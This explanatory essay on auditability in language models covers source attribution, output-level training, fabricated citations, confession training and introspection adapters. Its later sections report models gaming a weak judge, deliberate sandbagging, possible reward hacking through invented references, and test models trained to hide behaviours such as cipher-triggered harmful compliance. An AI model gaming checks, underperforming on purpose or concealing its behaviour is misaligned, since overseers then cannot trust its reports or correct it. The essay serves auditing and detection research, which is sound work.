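# Auditability in Language Models: What Training Can Provide and What Must Be Built In

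## What does it mean for a language model to be auditable?

A system is auditable if someone can use trustworthy evidence to reconstruct and check what it did. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Organisations increasingly use such models in decisions about healthcare, finance, employment and public services, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian note in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The people affected therefore have reason to ask where an answer came from and who is responsible if it is wrong.

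Developers can meet that demand in two broad ways. They can train a model to write in the form they want, such as answers with citations, or they can build a separate component, such as a search tool that fetches documents or a log that stores every request.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a bank's website what it would cost to pay off a mortgage early, and the assistant replies that the mortgage carries a 2% early-repayment charge. On an outstanding balance of £200,000, the charge would be £4,000, which is enough for the customer to care whether the figure is right and for the bank to care how the assistant produced it.

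### How a language model produces text

The reply depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training sets. The context is the text the model receives: the customer's question, the conversation so far, and any instructions or documents the bank has added.

Software first cuts this text into tokens, pieces that are mostly shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens and a typical context at around 100,000. The network passes the context through a stack of layers, and in each layer an attention mechanism combines information from different positions in the text. At the end every token in the vocabulary has a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

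pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and starts again.

Suppose that only two tokens are likely to follow the words "the early-repayment charge is", "2" with a score of 3 and "3" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the program will pick "2" about 88% of the time, and at a temperature of 2, about 73% of the time. Two customers with the same question and the same documents could therefore get different answers, and an investigator who asks the question again may not get the original answer.

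The calculation also outputs probabilities over tokens, with no separate record of sources. Unless software around the model intervenes, the model samples any citation in its reply from those probabilities, as it does the rest of the text.

The weights come mostly from pretraining. Developers run the network over 1 to 20 trillion tokens of text, by Krishnamurthy's account, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of each actual next token. Formally, they minimise the sum of −log p(actual next token) over every position in every document. Each term in that sum comes from an identifiable document, but all the terms affect the same weights, so by the end of training each document's contribution is mixed with all the others.

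Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, usually on far less data and for a narrower purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a specific dataset, such as example replies. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, based on human preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on automatic checks.

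Much fine-tuning works at the output level, using examples or rewards based only on the text the model produces. The bank could have its staff mark several thousand replies, giving credit to those that cite the fee schedule, and then train the model towards the replies that scored well. The staff would mark the replies without seeing the computation that produced them.

### The system around the network

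A customer always deals with a system built around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two, giving GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. It also notes that one company's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model. The bank's assistant probably works this way, in which case the supplier controls the weights and the bank controls the documents and instructions.

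An architectural feature is a part of the network, or of the system around it, whose function does not depend on what text the model produces. The simplest example is a logging program, which records the request and the reply even if the reply is bad or false. Another example is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a user asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model answers from these documents, which are added to its context without changing its weights. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) divides such a system into a component that searches, a component that condenses the findings, and the model that writes the answer.

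Real products often combine training with architecture. WebGPT, an early question-answering system, was a model fine-tuned on human feedback to use a text-based web browser well. The browser was built to return pages, but whether the model looked for good ones and reported them correctly depended on training. It therefore helps to ask whether a claim that a product "has citations" rests on its architecture or its training.

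*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the probability of an output y as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), where x is the prompt, E is external material such as retrieved documents or tool results, M is the model, T is the training data, and θ is the parameters (the weights). This is a reasonable list of what an investigator might need, although it leaves out the temperature. It also separates the possible sources of an output. The 2% might come from E, if the system fetched the fee schedule, or from T, if the training data included many mortgage pages.

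Pang and colleagues also sort the methods for finding sources by when the work happens. Developers can plant identifiers in the data or the model beforehand and look for them in the output, or analysts can start from the finished output and infer its likely origin.

### A source that supports and a source that causes

Source attribution means linking a statement to the document or data it comes from. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that two research communities used the word "attribution" for different things, so their paper, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguishes two senses of "comes from".

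Corroborative attribution points to a document that supports the statement. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a practical test for it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement s passes the test for a source P if an ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to P, s".

The test requires a statement that makes sense by itself. In their example, a system replies "he was 25 years old" in a dialogue about George Harrison's first solo album. An evaluator has to expand this into the claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The evaluator can then check the claim against a passage that gives his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release date in November 1968. The passage doesn't state his age, but the evaluator can calculate it from the two dates.

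A statement about a mortgage charge needs the same expansion. "It carries a 2% charge" must specify a particular product, and probably a particular date, before anyone can check it against the fee schedule. Even then, the test establishes only that the schedule supports the claim. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the truth of the source to other methods, so an answer that faithfully repeats last year's schedule would pass.

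Corroboration is also independent of the model. Worledge and colleagues point out that the same documents would support the same words if a different model had produced them. A customer with a copy of the schedule could do the check without access to the model.

Contributive attribution identifies the document or data that caused the model to make a statement. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparing the model's output with what it would have been if the model had been retrained without that source. The comparison can use the loss, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to the original answer, or it can use the meaning of the answers. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" without a certain training document, then by the comparison of meaning the document contributed, because the new answer does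 not support the original one. If it would have answered "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute in this sense, because the claim is the same.

Their formal definition covers only training data, but the same reasoning applies to text in the context. One can remove the fee schedule from the material given to the model and see whether the 2% still appears in its output.

Different users need different kinds of auditability. The customer mainly wants a document that supports the answer. A developer trying to find out why the assistant keeps quoting a wrong charge needs the cause, which a supporting document will not provide. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tracing behaviour to the particular training examples that caused it also serves safety, because it lets overseers study how harmful behaviour emerges and lets developers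 choose safer data.

### Transparency, auditability and accountability

Transparency is the availability of true information about how a model or system produced its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes algorithmic transparency, the degree to which people can know the factors behind an output, from institutional transparency, the degree to which organisations publicly disclose information such as their training data and safety measures. Algorithmic transparency is demanding because the factors include the model's inner workings, its training and data, the input features that mattered, and the decisions the model would have made in other circumstances.

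How a developer releases a model affects what outsiders can learn about it. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes three tiers. Users of a closed model can reach it only through the developer's interface. Users of an open-weight model can download and run the weights, but the developer only partly discloses the data, so they cannot know what biases or preferences entered during training. Open-source developers also publish the training process. However, ordinary training is not deterministic, so a second run of the same recipe may produce different weights. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm exactly how the published model came about unless the developers used operations that give identical results every time.

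An organization can have detailed information about a model without having a record of a particular conversation, and vice versa. A bank that runs a fully open-source model but keeps no logs could be unable to establish what its assistant told a customer last Tuesday. Another bank might use a closed model and keep good enough records to reconstruct its assistant's conversations, while knowing little about why the network computed what it did.

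Auditability adds evidence about the particular case. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing for agents, meaning models that call tools and act on the world, but the distinction applies to simpler assistants too. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible: the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

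In Nian and colleagues' framework, an auditor has to reconstruct the events and their context, judge them against the policy, identify who is responsible and decide whether the evidence is reliable. Suppose the bank has a rule that the assistant may quote charges only from the fee schedule in force that day. If the log includes the reply but not the version of the schedule, the auditor can't determine whether the reply complied. They call this result undecidable and show that more log entries don't help if every entry omits the necessary field.

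Nian and colleagues use the same reasoning against two common objections. The first is that companies already monitor their systems. Monitoring can show an operator that something happened but still fail to record approvals or the caller's identity, or to protect the record from later changes. The second is that better-behaved models will make audits less important. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model, one whose conduct always matches what people intend, remains unauditable inside a system that keeps poor records. This seems right by definition, since good conduct is different from evidence of good conduct. How useful that evidence is in practice is an empirical question, which they address with tests of their own tools.

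In their framework, the responsible party may be a software component, or a chain running from a user through an agent to an outside service. Locating the faulty component helps with repairs, but a component cannot give reasons to a regulator or refund £4,000. Accountability in the fuller sense also requires identifiable people or organisations whom others can question and who can be made to bear consequences. Auditability is necessary for this but not sufficient, because a bank may hold perfect records and have nobody with a duty to act on them.

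### Three questions about one mortgage

With these terms in place, the customer's 2% raises three separate questions:

- Which document contains the charge?
- Did that document cause the answer?
- Which version of the model answered, and with what material in front of it?

To find the document, someone has to compare the reply with the bank's documents, and needs enough context to know which mortgage the reply refers to. They don't need access to the network.

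The wording of the answer doesn't show whether the document caused it. The customer would see the same sentence whether the assistant took the 2% from the schedule in its context, reproduced a figure common on other lenders' websites in its training data, or repeated one that recurred in the example replies used for fine-tuning. In the research literature, a citation is faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and influenced the model. An engineer could delete the schedule and ask again, but each reply is a random draw, so a single repetition would prove little.

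The version and the material have to be recorded outside the model. If the customer complains six months later, the supplier may have fine-tuned the model since then, and the bank may have replaced the schedule, both of which are normal maintenance. Asking the old question again would only test the current assistant. The bank needs an audit trail, which Ojewale and colleagues define as a chronological and tamper-evident record from which an organisation can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it.

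Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A schedule can support the 2% even if it did not influence the reply. It can also cause the reply without supporting it, for example if it lists 1.5% for this customer's product and the model took the 2% from the next row. A complete log can prove that the schedule was in the context without showing whether the model used it.

The bank might hope to settle all three by rewarding the model in training for replies that cite the right document, describe truthfully how they arose, and state the version and the material behind them. We need to test how far such training can go for each, and where someone has to build a mechanism, open the training data or keep a separate record instead.

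## What can training on outputs change, and what does it leave open?

Training on outputs changes which text a model is likely to write. This can teach the bank's assistant to cite the fee schedule. Whether it also teaches the assistant to use the schedule depends on what the people or programs grading the replies can observe.

### How judged text changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a reply that the developer wants. Suppose a bank employee answers a question with "The early-repayment charge is 2%, according to the fee schedule." The training program feeds the question and reply to the model and records the probability p that the model gave to each token the employee wrote. The loss is the sum of −log p over the tokens, as in pretraining, except that it usually includes only the reply's tokens.

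The program then calculates how to lower the loss. With softmax at a temperature of 1, the score of the correct token should rise in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and the score of every other token should fall in proportion to its own probability. If the correct token is "2" and the model gives it a probability of 88% and "3" a probability of 12%, the adjustment is 0.12 upwards for "2" and 0.12 downwards for "3". An algorithm called backpropagation carries these adjustments back through the layers, and the program changes each weight slightly. After several thousand examples, the model is more likely to give a source after a figure, even when a question only resembles those in the examples.

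The example contains the employee's sentence but doesn't show the employee opening the schedule. If the schedule is in the context, the model can lower the loss by copying from it. If the developer left it out, the model can lower the loss only by producing both the 2% and the schedule's name from its weights, so the training teaches it to cite a document it never received.

Reinforcement learning starts from replies that the model generates itself. Suppose the program draws four replies to one question, and the staff give 1 point to the two that cite the schedule and 0 to the other two. The average is 0.5. A common kind of update moves the weights θ in the direction

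(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability of reply y after prompt x, r is the reward for that reply, b is the average reward, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the reply more likely. The replies with citations are 0.5 above the average and become more likely, while the others become less likely. The reward covers the reply as a whole, so a reply that reached the right figure by luck gets the same reward as one that reached it by reading.

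People can't rate millions of replies, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate human preferences. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the replies' rewards. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, the probability is 88%. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the same human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

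### Habits that training can instil

There is good evidence that training on outputs teaches models to cite. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at successive stages of training. Each checkpoint answered 900 questions on case law, scientific papers and medical research under four prompts. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation.

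| Model family | Pretraining only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. Part of it probably reflects the model learning to follow instructions in general, since a model with only pretraining often just continues the text.

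Developers can teach quotation in the same way, and a program can compare the quoted words with the document character by character. Teaching a model to express uncertainty is harder, because the result depends on how the judge scores "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better whenever p is below 50%. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that confident errors persist because training and tests reward guessing over abstaining.

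Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference in a passage from a medical paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%. Both wrote that they could not supply reliable bibliographic details. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time. The study shows that a model without a search tool can abstain often, but it can't isolate training as the cause.

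Training a model to say that it is an AI is easier than training it to report its sources accurately, because the statement is true in every conversation and a judge can mark it from the text alone. A claim such as "I took this figure from the fee schedule" can be true in one conversation and false in another with identical text.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how they want their models to behave, and they use these documents to guide training. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for truthfulness and for confidence that matches the evidence. Claude should have no hidden agenda, should not lie about itself or its reasoning, and should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Anthropic also wants the reasoning Claude writes before an answer to reflect the reasoning that actually drives its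 behaviour.

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out lying by default, including deliberately leaving out information that would change the user's understanding. They also rank answers by confidence and correctness, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A developer could turn this ranking almost directly into a scoring rule if the judge knows which answers are right.

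The request about reasoning is harder to turn into a score. A judge can read the written reasoning and mark whether it is clear and consistent with the answer, but it is also text the model produced. The same difficulty applies to confessions, a method in which developers reward a model for a separate report on its conduct.

### Two models with the same answers

The difficulty follows from the definition of the reward. If a judge sees only the prompt x and the reply y, the reward is some function R(x, y), and the average reward of a model π is

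J(π) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from π(y | x)

This formula depends on the model only through the probabilities of its replies. Two models that give the same replies with the same probabilities therefore have the same average reward, whatever happens inside them, so the reward provides no basis for selecting one over the other.

Suppose the bank trains two assistants with the fee schedule in the context. One, the reading model, finds the charge in the schedule and reports it with a citation. The other, the recalling model, produces the charge from its weights and then cites the schedule. On ordinary questions the recalled charge matches the schedule, so both models give the same correct answer and citation, and both score 1.0.

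Now the bank alters 10% of the schedules used in training so that they contradict what the model remembers. A schedule that used to give 2% gives 1.7%, and the judge marks each reply against the altered version. The reading model replies 1.7% and still scores 1. The recalling model replies 2%, cites a document that contradicts it, and scores 0. These scores are an illustration, not measurements:

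| Training documents | Reading model | Recalling model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Altered | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 90% ordinary, 10% altered | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The fine-tuning method and the judge's rule are the same as before, but the prompts now include cases where reading and recalling lead to different text, so the reward can distinguish them. The limit therefore comes from what the training signal can detect, not from fine-tuning itself. Some researchers already train search agents with rewards that test whether the agents rely on a source.

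Real training data already contains some conflicts between a model's memory and the document, because prices change and memory goes out of date. If the two disagree in a fraction f of the prompts, a model that answers from memory scores 1 − f on average. With a conflict in one prompt out of a thousand, it scores 0.999, which leaves only a small advantage for reading the document. A network may still learn to read because reading is easier than memorising every bank's charges. Training would then produce the behaviour the bank wants, but a perfect score on ordinary questions would not show that the model was reading the document.

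Even with altered documents, the bank can't be sure that an answer came from the schedule. A model could recall the charge, scan the schedule for a conflicting figure, and change its answer only if it found one. It would score 1.0 on both ordinary and altered schedules. But it would still answer 2% if someone deleted an ordinary schedule from its context, so by the test of removal, the schedule did not cause that answer. To distinguish this model from the reading model, the bank would have to include prompts without the schedule and reward the assistant for withholding the figure.

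### Why a habit is not a guarantee

Even when the reward measures the right thing, training improves replies only on average. It raises the probability of good replies on the training prompts, but the program still draws each new reply at random. Suppose 98% of the assistant's replies cite the schedule correctly and the bank receives 10,000 mortgage questions a month. About 200 customers will get a reply without a correct citation, and customers can't tell from the 98% figure whether their own reply is one of the 200.

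Rewording the prompt can also change the rate. Naboulsi held the weights fixed and compared a plain question with one that asked for at least two academic citations. Among fine-tuned checkpoints, the request for citations raised the estimated probability that an answer contained at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources gave about 45%, so length explains only part of the increase. Across all checkpoints, instructing the model to prefer uncertainty to a wrong citation lowered the share of answers with any citation from 68% under the plain question to 32%.

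If a bank tested its assistant under one set of instructions, the results would therefore be weak evidence of how the assistant behaves under another. A program can check every reply before the customer sees it and block citations to documents outside the bank's files, and it applies the same rule whatever the prompt.

### References that don't exist

Invented references are a useful test of trained citing habits because anyone can check for them by searching for the title, without looking inside the model. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya et al., 2023) found that 47% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated. Walters and Wilder reported 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4 in the same year. These models are now several generations old.

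More recently, Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026, all without web search, on 69 passages. They searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models cited. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a reference whose title matched no paper. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, so the overall average mainly reflects which models the researchers chose.

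Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, in large part because it often declined to give a reference. When it did give one, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%. Declining kept many false references from reaching users, but it did not make the remaining ones reliable.

Even references with real titles often contained errors. When the title and an identifier led to the same real paper, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the list of authors was correct only 51.7% of the time. Models typically gave the correct first author and invented the others. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got every field right in 54.6% of its responses. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages, so the share of usable citations could be even lower.

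For the 2026 audit in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 health questions to each of five consumer chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) in February 2025, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). References were 40% complete on average, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The chatbots refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which may have made the answers look worse than in everyday use, and the products have changed since early 2025.

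Some invented references reach the scientific literature. A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 covered 500,000 science, engineering and computing papers published from January 2023 to March 2026. According to Columbia University's announcement, in Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), an automated check of 21.6 million references flagged 1,135, in 619 papers, because nobody could find the cited titles online. Two experts reviewed 400 of these and confirmed 85.8% as fabricated. The number of affected papers per 10,000 rose from 6.3 in 2023 to 15.4 in 2025 and 23.0 in the first quarter of 2026.

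The *PNAS* study didn't test any language models, so it can't show how many of these references came from one. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but other changes in publishing could also have contributed. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a similar rise in medical papers, for which the researchers also mentioned paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale, as a possible explanation. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) adds indirect evidence for the role of language models. Its audit of 111 million references found that non-existent ones were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance.

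### Does training cause the inventions?

Naboulsi asked whether invented references are a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a proxy measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. This could happen if a judge gave credit for citations without looking them up. On questions about real but little-cited works, the estimated probability of a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining alone to 56.7% at the final training stage. A later analysis that added three checkpoints found a rise from 8.1% to 44.8%.

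These rates need some caution. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to classify most of the citations, and in a hand-checked sample of 150, its verdicts led to the right label about 72% of the time, after weighting. It usually erred by labeling real citations as fabricated, so the true rates may be lower. The models with only pretraining also cited very little, which kept their fabrication rates down but doesn't show that their citations were more reliable.

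Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, to see what an unchecked reward would favour. It preferred the fully trained model's answer to the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs. The preference almost disappeared, at 52%, when both answers had the same number of citations. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, with hardly any extra credit for a convincing appearance.

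Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The study had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest, but this did not happen. Most of the rise had also occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern if a model learns to supply citations on request and does so even when it cannot recall a real one. An experiment that changed the reward during training, for example by looking up every reference and penalising the false ones, could distinguish between the two explanations.

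A judge can make that correction from the text and a library catalogue, but the network's internal activity may offer more information. Naboulsi trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, to separate fabricated citations from real ones in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. Given one of each from questions outside its training set, the probe ranked the fabricated citation as more suspect about 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same task. The result suggests that internal values can help identify fabrications that a judge reading only the reply might miss, but it comes from one small model with compressed weights and does not establish that the model knows a citation is false.

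## Can a model be trained to report truthfully on its own conduct?

A self-report is a model's own statement about its conduct, its reasoning or the behaviour it has learned. If self-reports were reliable, an auditor could ask the bank's assistant whether it took the 2% from the fee schedule instead of examining the network's internal values. Developers can train a model to write such reports, but making them true is harder because something in the training has to distinguish true reports from false ones.

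### A second output with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training a model to admit that it broke an instruction or took a shortcut. OpenAI tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered the user, the operator sends a further instruction that asks for a report on the answer. OpenAI calls this second output a confession. It has to contain:

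- every instruction, constraint and objective, explicit or implicit, that the answer should have satisfied
- an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list is, how accurate the analysis is and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model gets the counts wrong but writes "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, which can fool a grader. In its confession, the model then marks the word-count objective as failed.

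Suppose the bank's assistant invents a charge and the judge gives the answer 1 point because it looks right. If the assistant admitted the invention in the answer itself, it would lose the point. With a separate reward for the confession, it keeps that point and can earn another for an accurate report. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that researchers trained confessions 25% of the time, on different examples from those used for the main task. If developers used confessions to penalise bad answers, they would also reward any model that misbehaved without confessing.

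*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually an easier way for a model to score well on a confession than fooling the judge, though a model could learn to do either. On a hard programming task, a model might have a 10% chance of finding a real solution and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so the main reward favours the trick. In the confession, honesty earns more on average whenever the judge is more likely to accept an honest report than a lie. An admission that the program only returns the expected test results is easy to write and verify, so the judge could accept it almost every time, even if lies get through half the time.

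This argument works best for misconduct that a judge can see once someone points it out, such as the trick in the code. But the text may not show whether the assistant read the 2% or recalled it. The problem of two models with identical answers then returns, and their confessions are identical too.

OpenAI's confession training doesn't require correct labels. The judge rewards a structured account of what the model did, backed by evidence, so developers can train confessions on almost any task.

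### Training against a weak judge

OpenAI tested the argument by using a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. During training the model learned to exploit this, so the judge caught fewer and fewer of the failures in the main answers. But the model confessed to more of its failures, reaching nearly 100% by the end of training, even though the same weak judge was scoring the confessions.

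This is good evidence that a judge that is weak on the main task need not be weak at judging the confession. But the evidence comes from only one kind of task, and that task favors this result, since even a judge that counts poorly can check the count in a single sentence identified in the confession.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because the untrained model already tended to claim good behaviour or not to mention its conduct. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often identified the misbehaviour as the reason an objective had failed, and less often wrote that it was unsure. Some of this improvement could be in thoroughness rather than honesty.

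Results worsened on one test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model was told in the prompt that its developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%. This omission is serious for an auditor because a deliberate wrong answer calls for a different response from an ordinary mistake.

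OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not detect its mistake. If this is right, few were deliberate lies, but confessions cannot be relied on to catch mistakes the model does not notice. If the bank's assistant misreads the schedule and takes the charge from the wrong row, the same misreading can lead it to report that it complied. The tests were also designed to induce misbehaviour in the answer, so they provide less evidence about a model with a strong incentive to lie in the confession.

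### What the 4.4% counts

OpenAI's headline result is a 4.4% probability of a false negative, averaged over its tests. OpenAI sorts all runs into four outcomes, according to whether the model complied and whether it confessed, and defines a false negative as a run in which it did neither. The 4.4% is therefore a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, rather than the share of violations that the model failed to confess.

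If v is the share of runs with a violation and c is the share of violations that the model confesses, then

false negatives as a share of all runs = v(1 − c)

A rate of 4.4% means 44 unconfessed violations in 1,000 runs. How bad that is depends on how many violations there were. The numbers of violations below are illustrations:

| Violations in 1,000 runs | Unconfessed violations | Share of violations missed |
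|---|---|---|
| 60 | 44 | 73% |
| 170 | 44 | 26% |
| 440 | 44 | 10% |

One secondary report gives a confession rate of at least 74%. If that rate is c, the share of violations confessed, it is consistent with the 4.4% figure when about 17% or more of runs contained violations. This estimate is approximate because averages over several tests don't combine exactly. In 1,000 runs with 170 violations, 44 violations would go unconfessed. Misreading the 4.4% as a share of violations would put that number at only 7 or 8.

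The difference also matters when a company moves from tests to ordinary use. Suppose the bank's assistant breaks a rule in 1% of its replies and still confesses to 74% of those violations. The false-negative rate falls from 4.4% to 0.26% only because violations are rarer, and the assistant still fails to report 26% of them.

Results varied widely between tests, which the average does not show. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of 12 evaluations and to less than half in the other.

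According to the article, 42.2% of runs across five evaluations of hallucination had neither a hallucination nor a confession, 39.2% had both, 11% had a confession but no hallucination, and 2.9% had a hallucination but no confession. These figures add up to only 95.3%, so there is an error or omission. As printed, they imply that the model failed to confess 7% of its hallucinations (2.9 out of every 42.1). If the missing 4.7% of runs were also unconfessed hallucinations, that share would rise to 16%. The printed figures also imply that about 22% of the confessions were to hallucinations that had not happened, so an auditor would have to check the confessions as well as the denials.

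### Models whose correct report is already known

A confession judge has to work out from a conversation whether the model's report is accurate. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving models known behaviours and then training them to describe those behaviours.

The researchers fine-tune many copies of one base model, giving each a chosen behaviour. One copy downplays fire risks, for example, and another introduces errors when a user asks it to correct spelling. The published counts add up to 682 models in eight categories. The researchers then train a single small add-on, the introspection adapter, that makes all these copies describe what they learned.

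The add-on is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. LoRA changes a large table of weights by adding the product of two much thinner tables to it. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, which has 25 million entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 needs only 160,000 numbers.

In training, the researchers attach the adapter to one copy after another and ask questions such as whether it has any unusual characteristics that appear only for certain prompts. They adjust the adapter to minimise

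L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the change that gave copy i its behaviour, A is the adapter, x is the question and y is the correct description. Training updates only A. Because the same adapter has to produce a different description for each copy, making the answer depend on Δᵢ can lower the loss much further than learning one stock reply. A second stage uses direct preference optimisation to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

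This is still fine-tuning on text, but the researchers know what each model learned because they put it there, so the text includes information a judge could not have got from an ordinary reply.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests. The models had been trained not to admit these behaviours when questioned. An AI investigator could chat with each model, use an auditing tool and make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The lead over the next-best tool is modest, and ten guesses is generous.

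The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, though one correct description among many false ones would be enough to count.

Results on other models were mixed. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while responding normally to plain-text requests. Attaching the adapter and having another model condense the answers into five guesses identified the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

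Another model had learned 52 behaviours that all served one hidden aim, a high score from a reward model. It reported 16 of them with the adapter, compared with 2 without it. But it never stated the aim, so an auditor could have listed those behaviours and still missed what connected them.

### False reports and the shared base

The adapter often makes models claim behaviours they don't have. With it, two sandbagging models from a UK AI Security Institute detection exercise claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. Even this difference is useful, because ten other detection methods had failed to identify the two sandbagging models reliably.

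A single claim of sandbagging is still weak evidence. Suppose an auditor asks each of 100 models one question, and 10 of the models sandbag. At these rates, about 3 of the sandbagging models and 14 of the others would claim to sandbag, so only 19% of the claims would be correct. Repeated questions would help separate the two groups, but the auditor would need results from comparable models to know how often models that don't sandbag claim to.

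The method also depends on a shared base model. The main experiments all used fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The adapter is a change to that model's weights, so a supplier that moved to another base would have to create a new set of copies and train a new adapter. This is expensive, but a finished adapter is cheap to apply to many versions of the same base.

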